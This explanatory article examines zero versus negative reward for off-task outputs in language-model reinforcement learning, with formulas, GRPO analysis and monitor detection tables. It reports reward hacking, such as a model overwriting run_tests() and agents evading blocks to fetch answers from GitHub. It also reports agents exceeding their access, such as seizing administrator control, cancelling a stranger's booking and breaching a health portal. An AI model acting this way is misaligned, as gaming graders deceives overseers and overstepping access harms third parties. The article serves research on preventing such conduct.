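# Zero or negative reward for off-task outputs in language-model training

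## Off-task outputs and how a reward changes a model

A large language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In some attempts, the model goes off task by tampering with the test that grades it, ignoring the required format, or doing something its instructions prohibit. A designer who detects such an output can give it zero reward, give it a negative reward, or drop it from training.

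Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a small example of the problem. They gave Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, medium and hard programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Each exercise included the statement that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The grading program loaded the model's code and then called that function, which held the real tests. If the model's answer also defined run_tests(), that definition replaced the original, and the grader ran it instead. A run_tests() that returned at once without checking anything earned the same marks as a correct program. The model learned this trick during training, without having been prompted or fine-tuned to use it. In other versions of the trick, run_tests() checked only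 the easy examples from the problem statement or printed the test values without comparing them to anything.

### Success, honest failure and off-task output

Wong and colleagues sort the model's programs by whether they pass the real tests and whether they try to replace those tests. Choosing rewards requires distinguishing only three outcomes. A success solves the task within the bounds the designer set. An honest failure stays within those bounds but does not solve the task. An off-task output falls outside the bounds, whether or not the automatic grader would accept it.

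Under that last condition, a few programs that overwrote run_tests() and then failed their own version of it are off-task. So are others that overwrote it but also contained a correct solution, and so gained nothing by overwriting it. Wong and colleagues keep the term "reward hacking" for programs that pass their own tests and fail the real ones, which fits the general meaning of getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is thus one kind of off-task output, and much off-task output earns no reward.

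Tampering with the grader, as in the run_tests() case, is the most studied kind of off-task output. Malformed output is a more ordinary kind. In the graph-search task of *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the model has to write its final path inside a \boxed{} command. The reward function reads only the string in the box, so a correct path written anywhere else earns no reward. A model can also take an illegal action, such as moving a rook diagonally in chess, or make a forbidden tool call. According to AAP's *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents took two unapproved actions, using the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden.

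A model may also answer a different question from the one it was given. For example, one of the LeetCode exercises asks for the median of two sorted arrays, but a model might write a program that merges the arrays and returns the merged list. Such an output is hard to distinguish from an honest failure, because a misreading and a failed attempt can produce the same code. A designer who wants to treat them differently needs a rule for telling them apart.

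Finally, a model can act beyond its authorised scope. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and removed a stranger from the list. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports a more serious case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

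### Sample, score, update

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model, which reinforcement learning calls a policy, and $\theta$ for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

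In reinforcement learning with a verifier, an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer, assigns a reward $R(x,y)$ to each output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The model is trained to raise the average reward over prompts and outputs. There are too many possible outputs to list, so training uses samples. In each cycle, the model writes several outputs, the verifier scores them, and an update changes the model's parameters. The next cycle samples from the updated model. In the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, each cycle used 16 prompts with 16 outputs each, and a run lasted 400 cycles.

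The update follows the policy gradient. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give its oldest form, which Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters most increases the log-probability of the output $y$. The procedure multiplies this direction by the reward, so a positive reward moves the parameters along it and makes the output more likely, while a negative reward moves them the opposite way. It averages these changes over the sampled outputs and updates the parameters.

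The reward applies to the output as a whole. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) explain that every token in a response receives the same reward, for instance +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Their experiments concern wrong answers in mathematics, not off-task outputs. The formula does not distinguish the line that redefines `run_tests()` from the sound code around it, so if the output loses reward, every token in it does too.

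A reward of 0 multiplies the direction by zero, so an output that earned 0 adds nothing to this simplest form of the update, however bad it was. If every output in the batch earned 0, the parameters don't change. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) examines a learner that bids in simulated auctions. The experiment doesn't involve language models or off-task outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. A policy that bids too low loses every auction and earns 0. Once an unlucky update has moved most bids below the winning level, nearly all samples earn 0, and later updates can do little to move the policy back. Some runs improved at first and then stayed near zero reward until the end of training.

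An output that earns 0 can still become rarer, because probabilities sum to one and any gain for a rewarded output comes from the others. Zhu and colleagues analyse this at the level of single tokens. Rewarding a sampled token raises its score and lowers the score of every alternative, by more for alternatives that were already likely. Penalising a sampled token lowers its score and shifts probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they were. With rewards of only 1 and 0, an off-task output's own reward contributes nothing to its decline, which happens when the model samples something better on the same prompt and that output earns a reward.

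### The baseline and the advantage

In practice almost no one trains on raw rewards. Samples are noisy, and a standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline $b$, a number that stands for the score to be expected on that prompt:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, (R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The difference $R - b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the output scored than the baseline. Its sign determines whether the output becomes more or less likely.

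Subtracting $b$ leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term is $b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own outputs. This average weights each output's gradient by its probability, which makes it equal to the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is 0. This holds as long as $b$ does not depend on the particular output it is compared with.

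A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but it greatly changes the effect of a single sampled output. If the baseline for a prompt is 0.5, an output that earned 0 has a weight of −0.5, and the step directly lowers its probability. Kumar and colleagues likewise observe that, in their auctions, samples that returned nothing carry negative weight when the baseline is positive. Without a baseline, a zero-reward output becomes less likely because rewarded outputs take probability from it, while with one, part of that decrease comes from samples of the output itself. Over the handful of samples in a real training step, the two methods can give different results, and the one with a baseline is usually steadier.

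It also follows that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, so rewards of 1 and 0 work as well as rewards of 0 and −1. Han and Hu point out an exception common in large training systems. Many of these systems generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Engineers correct for the difference by reweighting each sample, then cap the weights to keep them from growing too large. With capped weights, the term that the constant adds to the update no longer averages to zero, so the constant can change the update. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the problem when the weights apply to whole outputs, but Han and Hu show that it generally leaves a bias when they apply token by token.

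Older methods often trained a second network to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without one. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest of its group. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, who credit the method to Shao and colleagues (2024), write the advantage of output $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

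where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The group mean includes the output's own reward, which breaks the condition on $b$ above. The damage is slight: Han and Hu show that, before the division by $\sigma_R$, the result differs from a proper leave-one-out average only by a fixed factor, which the learning rate can absorb.

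If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt on that step. Plyusov and colleagues note that this happens whenever all the answers are right or all are wrong. It also happens when a group contains only failed attempts at the task and off-task outputs, and both earn the same reward. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ is more contested. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) cites work that found it biases the training objective without improving results, and some later systems leave it out. Whether a larger penalty has a larger effect depends partly on whether this division is used.

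### Honest failure as the point of comparison

The update responds to differences in reward within a group, so a reward of 0 has no fixed effect. An off-task output's reward has to be compared with what the model would have earned by trying and failing. Plyusov and colleagues give 1 as the usual reward for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one. If honest failures earn −1, an off-task output that also earns −1 receives no extra punishment. But an off-task output that earns 0 is penalized if honest failures earn 0.5 for tidy code.

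Zero schemes, penalty schemes and screening all rely on a monitor, which is the rule, classifier or judge model that flags off-task outputs during training. A zero scheme gives flagged outputs the same reward as an honest failure, normally 0. A penalty scheme gives them a lower reward than an honest failure, normally a negative number. Screening removes them from the update, so they don't push the model in either direction. A false positive, where the monitor flags a legitimate output, causes a different problem under each scheme.

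Published work does not always use the word "penalty" in this sense, and the run_tests() environment is a good example. Wong and colleagues pay 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Their standard penalty subtracts 3.0 from a flagged output, and they also try subtractions half and twice as large. Adding up the components gives these totals, with compiling code assumed for every hack:

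| Output | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, not flagged | 3.5 |
| Honest failure that compiles, not flagged | 0.5 |
| Successful hack, not flagged | 3.5 |
| Successful hack, flagged, 1.5 subtracted | 2.0 |
| Successful hack, flagged, 3.0 subtracted | 0.5 |
| Successful hack, flagged, 6.0 subtracted | −2.5 |

The standard penalty subtracts the credit the hack gained, so a hack that the monitor catches scores the same as an honest failure. This makes it a zero-reward scheme for successful hacks. Half the standard penalty leaves a caught hack well ahead of an honest failure, and only the double penalty puts it below one.

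The same subtraction can leave other outputs with a lower reward. An honest failure earns no credit for passing tests, so if the monitor flags it by mistake, its reward drops from 0.5 to −2.5, three points below that of the correctly flagged hack. The reward for a program that overwrote run_tests() and still failed its own tests would drop by the same amount.

Wong and colleagues calculate that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack receives an average reward of 0.8, because it gets 0.5 when the monitor catches it and 3.5 when the monitor misses it. They estimate that an honest attempt averages more, about 1.25, because roughly 35% of attempts succeed at the stage of training when hacking tends to start. But GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt with one another, and on an exercise the model cannot yet solve, an honest attempt receives at most 0.5, so a hack still has the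 higher expected reward.

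## The case for giving off-task outputs zero

A designer can write the zero scheme into the reward formula, so that an output earns something only if it stays within bounds and also solves the task:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is within bounds}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if both statements are true. Designers call this a gated reward because a correct answer gets no reward unless it passes the first test.

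*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes an all-or-nothing reward for teaching function calling, where the model writes a request to an outside program in a fixed format. A call earns 1 if its format is correct and its name, parameters and all other fields match a reference call. Otherwise it earns 0. For tasks that take several calls, every call must be well formed and the model must complete the task, as determined by either fixed rules or a judge model.

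The alternative is to add a separate bonus for good form. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one on tasks with a known solution, and adds 0.5 if the output puts its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. A correct answer therefore gets 1.5 with the tags and, if the verifier can still find it, 1 without them. A wrong answer with the tags gets −0.5. A gate would give 0 to both the correct answer without tags and the wrong answer with them. However, the bonus rewards form even when the answer is wrong, so a model can learn to use the tags before it can solve anything.

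Some designs reward parts of an output independently and make credit for other parts conditional. In *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), the format and the final answer each earn their own reward, but the reasoning score counts only if the answer is correct. *OmniRAG-Agent* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about long recordings, gives 0.5 for each required tag, up to 1, and credits a correct answer only when this format score reaches a threshold.

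### Why stop at zero

If the monitor catches every off-task output, cheating always earns a reward of 0, while an honest attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average. An honest attempt therefore earns more whenever $p$ is above zero. A penalty would widen the gap but not change which option is better. If the model in the run_tests() exercises had faced such a monitor, it would have gained nothing by replacing the tests.

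A cheat that the monitor misses gets the full reward, so honest work does better on average only if it succeeds more often than the monitor misses cheats. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a limit on how far training data can help a monitor detect hacks, which they define as wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They compare two training runs with the same prompts, model and verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Because the verifier gives the same rewards in both, the prompts, outputs and scores follow the same distribution. A monitor that uses only this data can't tell the runs apart, however much of it is collected. A rule against defining run_tests() avoids this problem because the designer already knows that such answers are out of bounds, but a trick that the designer hasn't thought of still passes the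 check and gets a reward of 1.

Such a trick can also spread. Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth climb in the verifier's reward and divide outputs into correct answers ($G$), hacks ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$). For each group, $\bar{s}$ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters most increases the log-probability of the group, and $q$ is the share of hacks among accepted answers. This share grows exactly when

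$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hacking. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with $q$, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of accepted answers to establish whether they are really correct. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed this. The limit weakens the argument from perfect detection, but it doesn't favour penalties, because a hack the monitor misses earns full reward under either scheme.

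A second argument is that a reward of zero limits the harm from the monitor's false positives. If flagged outputs earn 0, a mistaken flag removes a correct solution's credit but doesn't change the reward for an honest failure, which would have earned 0 anyway. In a group of eight outputs where four solve the task, the mean reward is 0.5, so each solution has an advantage of 0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. If the monitor wrongly flags one solution and it earns 0, the mean falls to 0.375 and that solution's advantage becomes −0.375. If it earns −1 instead, the mean falls to 0.25 and its advantage becomes −1.25. The zero scheme still makes a correct solution less likely, but the solution is penalized no more than an ordinary failure, which gives the designer more room to use a strict monitor.

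The zero scheme also has no penalty sizes to tune, whereas a penalty scheme can need several. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) uses three in its training for tool use. Each intermediate turn earns 0.1 if the call works, −0.1 if the format is right but the call fails, and −0.2 if the model breaks the format or invents a tool. Ending the task with the Finish tool earns 0.2, and reaching the five-turn limit without doing so earns −0.5. A judge model then adds 1 for a solved task, 0.5 for a partly solved one and 0 for an unsolved one.

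These values interact. A model that calls Finish at once and solves nothing earns 0.2, while one that makes two well-formed calls that both fail, then calls Finish without solving the task, earns 0. On a task it can't solve, the model earns more by quitting at once unless enough of its calls work. Whether it learns to quit depends on how often its calls fail and how often it solves the task, but the designer has to anticipate such cases for each new reward value.

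Even a very small penalty can affect what a model learns. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) subtracts 0.5 for a missing or unreadable response and 0.001 for every tool call. The tool-call penalty rises from 0 to its full size over 1,000 scoring steps, each covering one group of outputs. With 1,024 outputs per batch and 16 per group, this takes about 16 updates. Without the gradual increase, the paper reports, the model would learn "catastrophically conservative" tool use. When training mixed two tiers of tasks, the designers also had to set separate ramp lengths of 250 and 750 steps so that the full penalty took effect for both tiers at the same time. The tool calls were legitimate, so this is not a test of penalties for off-task outputs, but it shows how much tuning a penalty of 0.001 can require. Designers have to decide how strict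 the monitor should be whether they use a gate or penalties, so any tuning of the penalties is additional work.

Finally, a strict gate never makes declining better than trying. Declining earns 0 and trying earns either 0 or 1, so trying has a higher average reward unless the model has no chance of success. A penalty can make declining better. If an attempt has a 5% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of crossing a bound and earning −1, its average reward is −0.05, which is less than the 0 for declining.

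*RLVP* (2026) tested an extreme case of this, in which the only reward was a penalty for off-task actions that a program can detect, such as running a destructive command or making a call before its precondition holds. Task success fell to zero in every repetition, while every version without a penalty kept making progress. *RLVP* still recommends penalties, provided that a reward for the outcome remains the main signal. However, if no output in a group solves the task, all of them get the same outcome reward. Their rewards then differ only by the penalty, and the update for that group resembles the extreme case.

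### What developers assign

The best-known early design is that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had separate rewards for format and accuracy, according to Zeng and colleagues at Tencent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained that model with reinforcement learning directly after text prediction, without first having it imitate worked examples. The Tencent team kept both rewards and added the 0.5 format bonus in the same way.

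*GLM-4.5* has the clearest zero scheme. Besides the gate for function calls, it has a rule for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to complete a task. If an agent that searches the web or repairs software writes a malformed tool call, the system stops the run and gives all of it zero. The report calls this a "process format penalty", but the agent gets zero, the same reward as for a failed attempt.

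Z.ai penalised some faults instead of giving them zero. Mixed languages, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes often appeared in less than 1% of the model's outputs, so ordinary training rarely produced an example to learn from. The developers therefore collected prompts that were likely to trigger these faults and applied the penalties there. *GLM-4.5* does not give the sizes of the penalties.

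*GLM-5* (2026), the report on the next major version, describes binary success-or-failure rewards for reasoning tasks. Its account of post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, doesn't give a reward value for malformed tool calls or detected hacks. It says the developers exclude runs in which the software environment crashed, because a crash doesn't reflect the model's ability.

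Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes penalties instead. A run that exceeds the maximum number of turns loses reward. When a rule finds an invalid tool call, the penalty applies only to the tokens of that call. The report doesn't give the size of either penalty. It also describes a rule that blocks attempts to look up the answer to a programming task online, but states no reward value for those attempts.

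Other 2026 reports also subtract reward for bad form. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) penalises tool calls that the model places inside its private reasoning, where the system can't run them, and repeated calls to the same tool in one round. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model with about three billion parameters, scores each turn and penalises recurrent errors in the model's actions. During training, the error rate fell by about 20% and the overall task score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The run also rewarded task success, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also includes a penalty mechanism, along with several layers of defence against reward hacking.

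*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write weather reports from data, uses a rule that is close to a gate. A report earns a fixed −0.05 if the model hasn't successfully retrieved some of that data or if the report has fewer than 40 characters. The judge model may still score a usable report written without retrieved data, but that score is used only for monitoring. *Zephyrus-R1* treats malformed turns more leniently than *GLM-4.5* does. If the model returns code and a final report together, the system rejects the response but lets the run continue. If the model returns neither, it receives a correction.

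| Source | Off-task case | Value assigned |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-4.5* | Malformed function call | 0 |
| *GLM-4.5* | Malformed tool call during an agent's run | Run stops and earns 0 |
| *GLM-4.5* | Mixed languages, repetition, formatting mistakes | Penalty, size not stated |
| *GLM-5* | Malformed tool call or detected hack | Not stated in its account of post-training |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Invalid tool call | Penalty on the tokens of the call, size not stated |
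| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Looking up the answer online | Call blocked, no reward value stated |
| Zeng and colleagues | Missing tags | No 0.5 bonus |
| *Zephyrus-R1* | Report without retrieved data, or too short | −0.05 |
| *Knowledge is Not Enough* | Broken format or invented tool | −0.2 per turn |
| *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* | Missing or unreadable response | −0.5 |

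Developers haven't settled on zero, and most of the off-task cases for which they report a reward value involve malformed outputs. Their choices are also weak evidence about what works, because each value is one small part of a large training system.

### When every attempt fails

The main objection to the zero scheme is that it gives cheating the same reward as honest failure. If a group of 16 outputs contains five caught hacks and 11 honest failures, all 16 earn 0 and the group has no effect on the model. If the hacks had earned −1 instead, the model would have learned from the same group to avoid them.

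Large training runs often discard such groups. *MiMo-V2.6* samples 16 outputs per prompt and filters out groups in which all outputs pass or all fail. Producing outputs takes 43.8% of the computation in reinforcement learning for its larger model, so discarding groups wastes a lot of computation. With a strict gate, such a filter would also discard the group with five hacks, along with any evidence that the hacks were worse.

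The problem can become severe when a model stops producing the required format. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) reimplemented Search-R1, a method for training models to search for information, with a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer and 0 otherwise. At the end of training, none of 3,531 outputs had a valid format or matched the right answer. The paper attributes this collapse to the sparse reward. A negative reward for bad format could have helped while some outputs in a group were still well formed, but not after the collapse, because every output would have received the same negative reward.

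For the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, zero reward for failed runs is a key limitation of conventional training. Its solution is to pay a positive reward for meaningful progress within a failed run. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, make a similar case for instructions with several requirements. They divide an instruction into $K$ requirements and let $Y_k$ be 1 if the output meets requirement $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The strict score and the partial score are

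$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} Y_k \qquad\qquad \bar{S} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k$$

In one example, the answer must have three bullets, name Paris and avoid the word "travel". An output that meets two of these requirements has a strict score of 0 and a partial score of 2/3. A nonzero strict score requires meeting all $K$ requirements, which becomes harder as $K$ grows. If a model meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five about 33% of the time and all ten about 11% of the time. Training on partial scores improved results on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points. These experiments concern incomplete answers, not attempts to cheat.

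Defenders of zero reply that a verifier should rank only outputs that solve the task. Unit tests can establish that a program works, but they are a poor guide to which of two broken programs is better, and a model can exploit any score meant to measure this. The analysis by Dash and colleagues partly supports this reply. They show that averaging many independent judgements makes the score less noisy, but that partial credit also rewards incomplete outputs, and a longer checklist can't by itself remove that error. Off-task outputs make the problem worse. If one of ten requirements is to leave the tests alone, an output that tampers with them but meets the other nine has a partial score of 0.9. In a group where every output fails, it could have the highest score, and training would then reinforce it.

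*MiMo-V2.6* ranks solutions with a grader that compares the outputs in a group and distinguishes between those that pass the tests, for example by favouring shorter ones. This grading uses 12.7% of the computation for the larger model. It provides a signal among outputs that pass, but can't help a group in which none do.

A developer can also choose tasks on which some attempts succeed. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* limits this stage of training to relatively easy tasks. *GLM-4.5* starts with moderate problems and later moves to very hard ones, which the model failed in all of eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. In tests on a smaller model, scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising after the switch but levelled off when training stayed with moderate problems. That experiment involved wrong answers rather than off-task outputs, but it shows that changing the tasks can improve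 the results of training with rewards of zero and one.

The other reply is that the developer should close the loophole instead of penalizing its use. In the LeetCode exercises, the grader could run the real tests from a location the model's code can't overwrite. An attempt to replace the tests would then gain nothing, and whether it received zero or negative reward would matter much less. *GLM-5* describes such a fix. Its developers trained a model to write presentation slides and rewarded layouts with the right measurements. The model learned to cut off text that was too long and to manipulate the spacing, so the developers changed the program that displays and measures the slides until these tricks stopped working.

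The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* shows how much work this can take. Its software tasks come from real projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the correct fix is often public. The developers removed the links and later versions that revealed the answer, but in later stages of training, the agents reconnected to GitHub or downloaded the history by other means. The agents needed network access to install packages and read documentation, so the developers didn't cut it off. Instead, they blocked any tool call that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

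That rule would also block some legitimate installations, but the agent can try another way, and the block itself doesn't reduce its reward. After inspecting runs by hand, the developers concluded that they had effectively eliminated the hacking. Their earlier protections had worked only until the model became capable enough to find ways around them, so developers who rely on closing loopholes have to keep inspecting runs as training continues.

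## The case for subtracting reward

A designer who can't close every loophole has to rely on a monitor to catch hacks, and the monitor will miss some. If a caught hack gets zero reward, the same as an honest failure, a model that usually fails anyway loses little by trying to cheat. A large enough penalty for caught hacks outweighs the reward from the hacks that the monitor misses.

### How large the penalty has to be

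Let $R$ be the reward for a success, which an undetected hack also earns. Let $d$ be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, $p$ the probability that an honest attempt solves the task, and $-P$ the reward for a caught hack. An honest failure earns 0. The average rewards are then

$$\text{hack: } (1-d)R - dP \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } pR$$

and the honest attempt earns more when

$$P > \frac{R(1-d-p)}{d}$$

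If $p$ is at least as large as the miss rate $1-d$, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the zero scheme is enough. Otherwise, only a penalty above this threshold makes honest work earn more reward.

Suppose $R$ is 1 and the model solves 5% of its tasks honestly. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, the average reward under the zero scheme is 0.10 for a hack and 0.05 for an honest attempt. A penalty just above 0.056 for each caught hack makes the honest attempt the better choice. If the monitor catches only half the hacks, the average reward for a hack under the zero scheme is 0.50, ten times that of an honest attempt, and the penalty has to exceed 0.9. On a task the model can't solve at all, hacking has the higher average reward under the zero scheme unless the monitor catches every hack.

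Detection rates vary widely among real monitors. Wong and colleagues measured several monitors on held-out coding answers before using them in training. Some were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and others were language models acting as judges. The last column below shows the formula's result for each monitor's detection rate, again with $R=1$ and $p=0.05$.

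| Monitor | Hacks caught | Other outputs flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, high threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 6.3 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 0.86 |
| Probe, low threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.08 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 0.41 |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 0.09 |

The formula ignores false positives, which lower the return on honest work, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher. In the probe rows, lowering the probe's threshold almost removes the need for a penalty, but the probe then flags four in ten of the outputs that aren't hacks. A better judge raises detection without adding those false positives but takes more computation. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. A larger penalty takes no extra computation but makes each false positive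 more harmful.

### When the caught hacks cost too little

The run_tests() exercises show what happens below the threshold. The standard penalty only lowers a caught hack's reward to that of an honest failure, so $P$ in the formula is 0. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, one hack in ten still gets the full reward of 3.5, so hacks average 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure.

In Wong and colleagues' earlier version of the environment, the model learned to hack in one of three runs with such a monitor. At around step 50, the monitor missed a few hacks, which raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all outputs, so the updates made hacking more likely. By about step 100, hacks made up roughly 20% of the 256 outputs in each batch, enough for the monitor's hits and misses to average out, and their average reward settled near the predicted 0.8. The monitor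 was still about as accurate as before, but the penalty was too small.

A larger subtraction would have changed the sign. If the designer subtracts $s$ from each flagged output, a hack earns $3.5 - 0.9s$ on average, which drops below 0.5 once $s$ exceeds about 3.33. Subtracting 4.0 would give a caught hack −0.5 and bring the average over all hacks to −0.1.

That calculation holds only as an average over many hacks, and there are few early in training. If a batch contains three hacks and the monitor catches each with 90% probability, it will miss at least one about 27% of the time. If it misses exactly one, the average reward per hack is 1.5 with the standard subtraction and still 0.83 with a subtraction of 4.0. A designer who wants to stop hacking before it spreads therefore has a reason to set the subtraction well above the threshold.

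Wong and colleagues estimate that all honest attempts earn an average reward of about 1.25 at a solve rate of 35%. The average would be 1.55 if the monitor never flagged an honest attempt. Hacking earns 0.8, which is less than either figure even without a negative reward.

The comparisons with 0.5 and 1.25 both matter because the group average in GRPO depends on how often the model solves the exercise. The table shows the summed advantages of the ten hacks in a group of 16 outputs, where nine of the hacks are caught and the six honest attempts all compile. These are the sums before division by the standard deviation, with no false positives.

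| Honest attempts that succeed | 3.0 subtracted | 4.0 subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None of the six | +1.125 | −2.25 |
| Two of the six | −2.625 | −6.0 |

With the standard subtraction, training pushes towards hacking in one group and away from it in the other, even though the monitor and the hacks are the same. Two successes in the second group raise its average reward from 0.69 to 1.06, which is more than hacks earn. Subtracting 4.0 instead pushes against hacking in both groups.

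A solve rate of 35% is an average over exercises, and a model may solve some of them nearly every time and others never. Hacking can still earn more reward than a real attempt on the exercises the model never solves, even if it would earn less at the average solve rate.

A designer can also raise $p$ instead of $P$ by training on easier problems. Wong and colleagues compared their usual exercises, on which the model started with a 20% success rate, with an easier set on which it started at 49%. Without a monitor, every run on the harder set learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on the easier set, where hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. Hacking was also less frequent on the easier problems in monitored runs. But easier problems didn't remove the incentive, since an undetected hack still earned as much as a correct program. They also don't help a developer who wants the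 model to learn from problems it rarely solves, which is where the argument for a penalty is strongest.

### When off-task conduct is worse than failure

Deterrence aside, a designer may want the reward to reflect how bad an output is. Under the zero scheme, an agent that breaks into a system and gets caught scores the same as one that tries the task and fails. If the break-in is worse, the designer needs a third reward value, lower than the one for an honest failure.

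An OpenAI technical report from August 2026 describes a case where this ordering would matter. During training, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set its update time to a particular value, but the interface had no control for setting the time. The agent found that its browser ran with administrator privileges and overwrote a system file to give itself full control of the machine. It then changed the time and received a positive reward. If the grader had caught this and given a reward of 0, the agent would still have scored no worse than one that reported that it couldn't set the time, which most designers would prefer.

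OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult, in runs of this size, to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. When a task has no legitimate solution, $p$ is 0, so under the zero scheme any hack that might go unnoticed has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

The same report examines what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 during ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Some agents set up an unauthorised message board and looked for solutions in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This off-task conduct was concentrated on tasks where honest work had never succeeded. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Because this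 happened in an evaluation, it can't show what a different reward would have done.

However, a penalty requires a clear idea of what counts as off task. OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want an agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, so the boundary is hard to draw during training. If the monitor mistakes a useful shortcut for a hack, a penalty discourages the shortcut more than a reward of zero would. Penalizing an agent for seizing administrator control or replacing the grader's tests is safer, because legitimate work seldom requires either.

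Lowering the reward for a hack also affects similar behaviour. A program that hacks by defining run_tests() shares that line with programs the monitor doesn't flag, such as those that overwrite the tests but also solve the exercise. Training that makes the flagged programs less likely tends to make the shared line less likely too.

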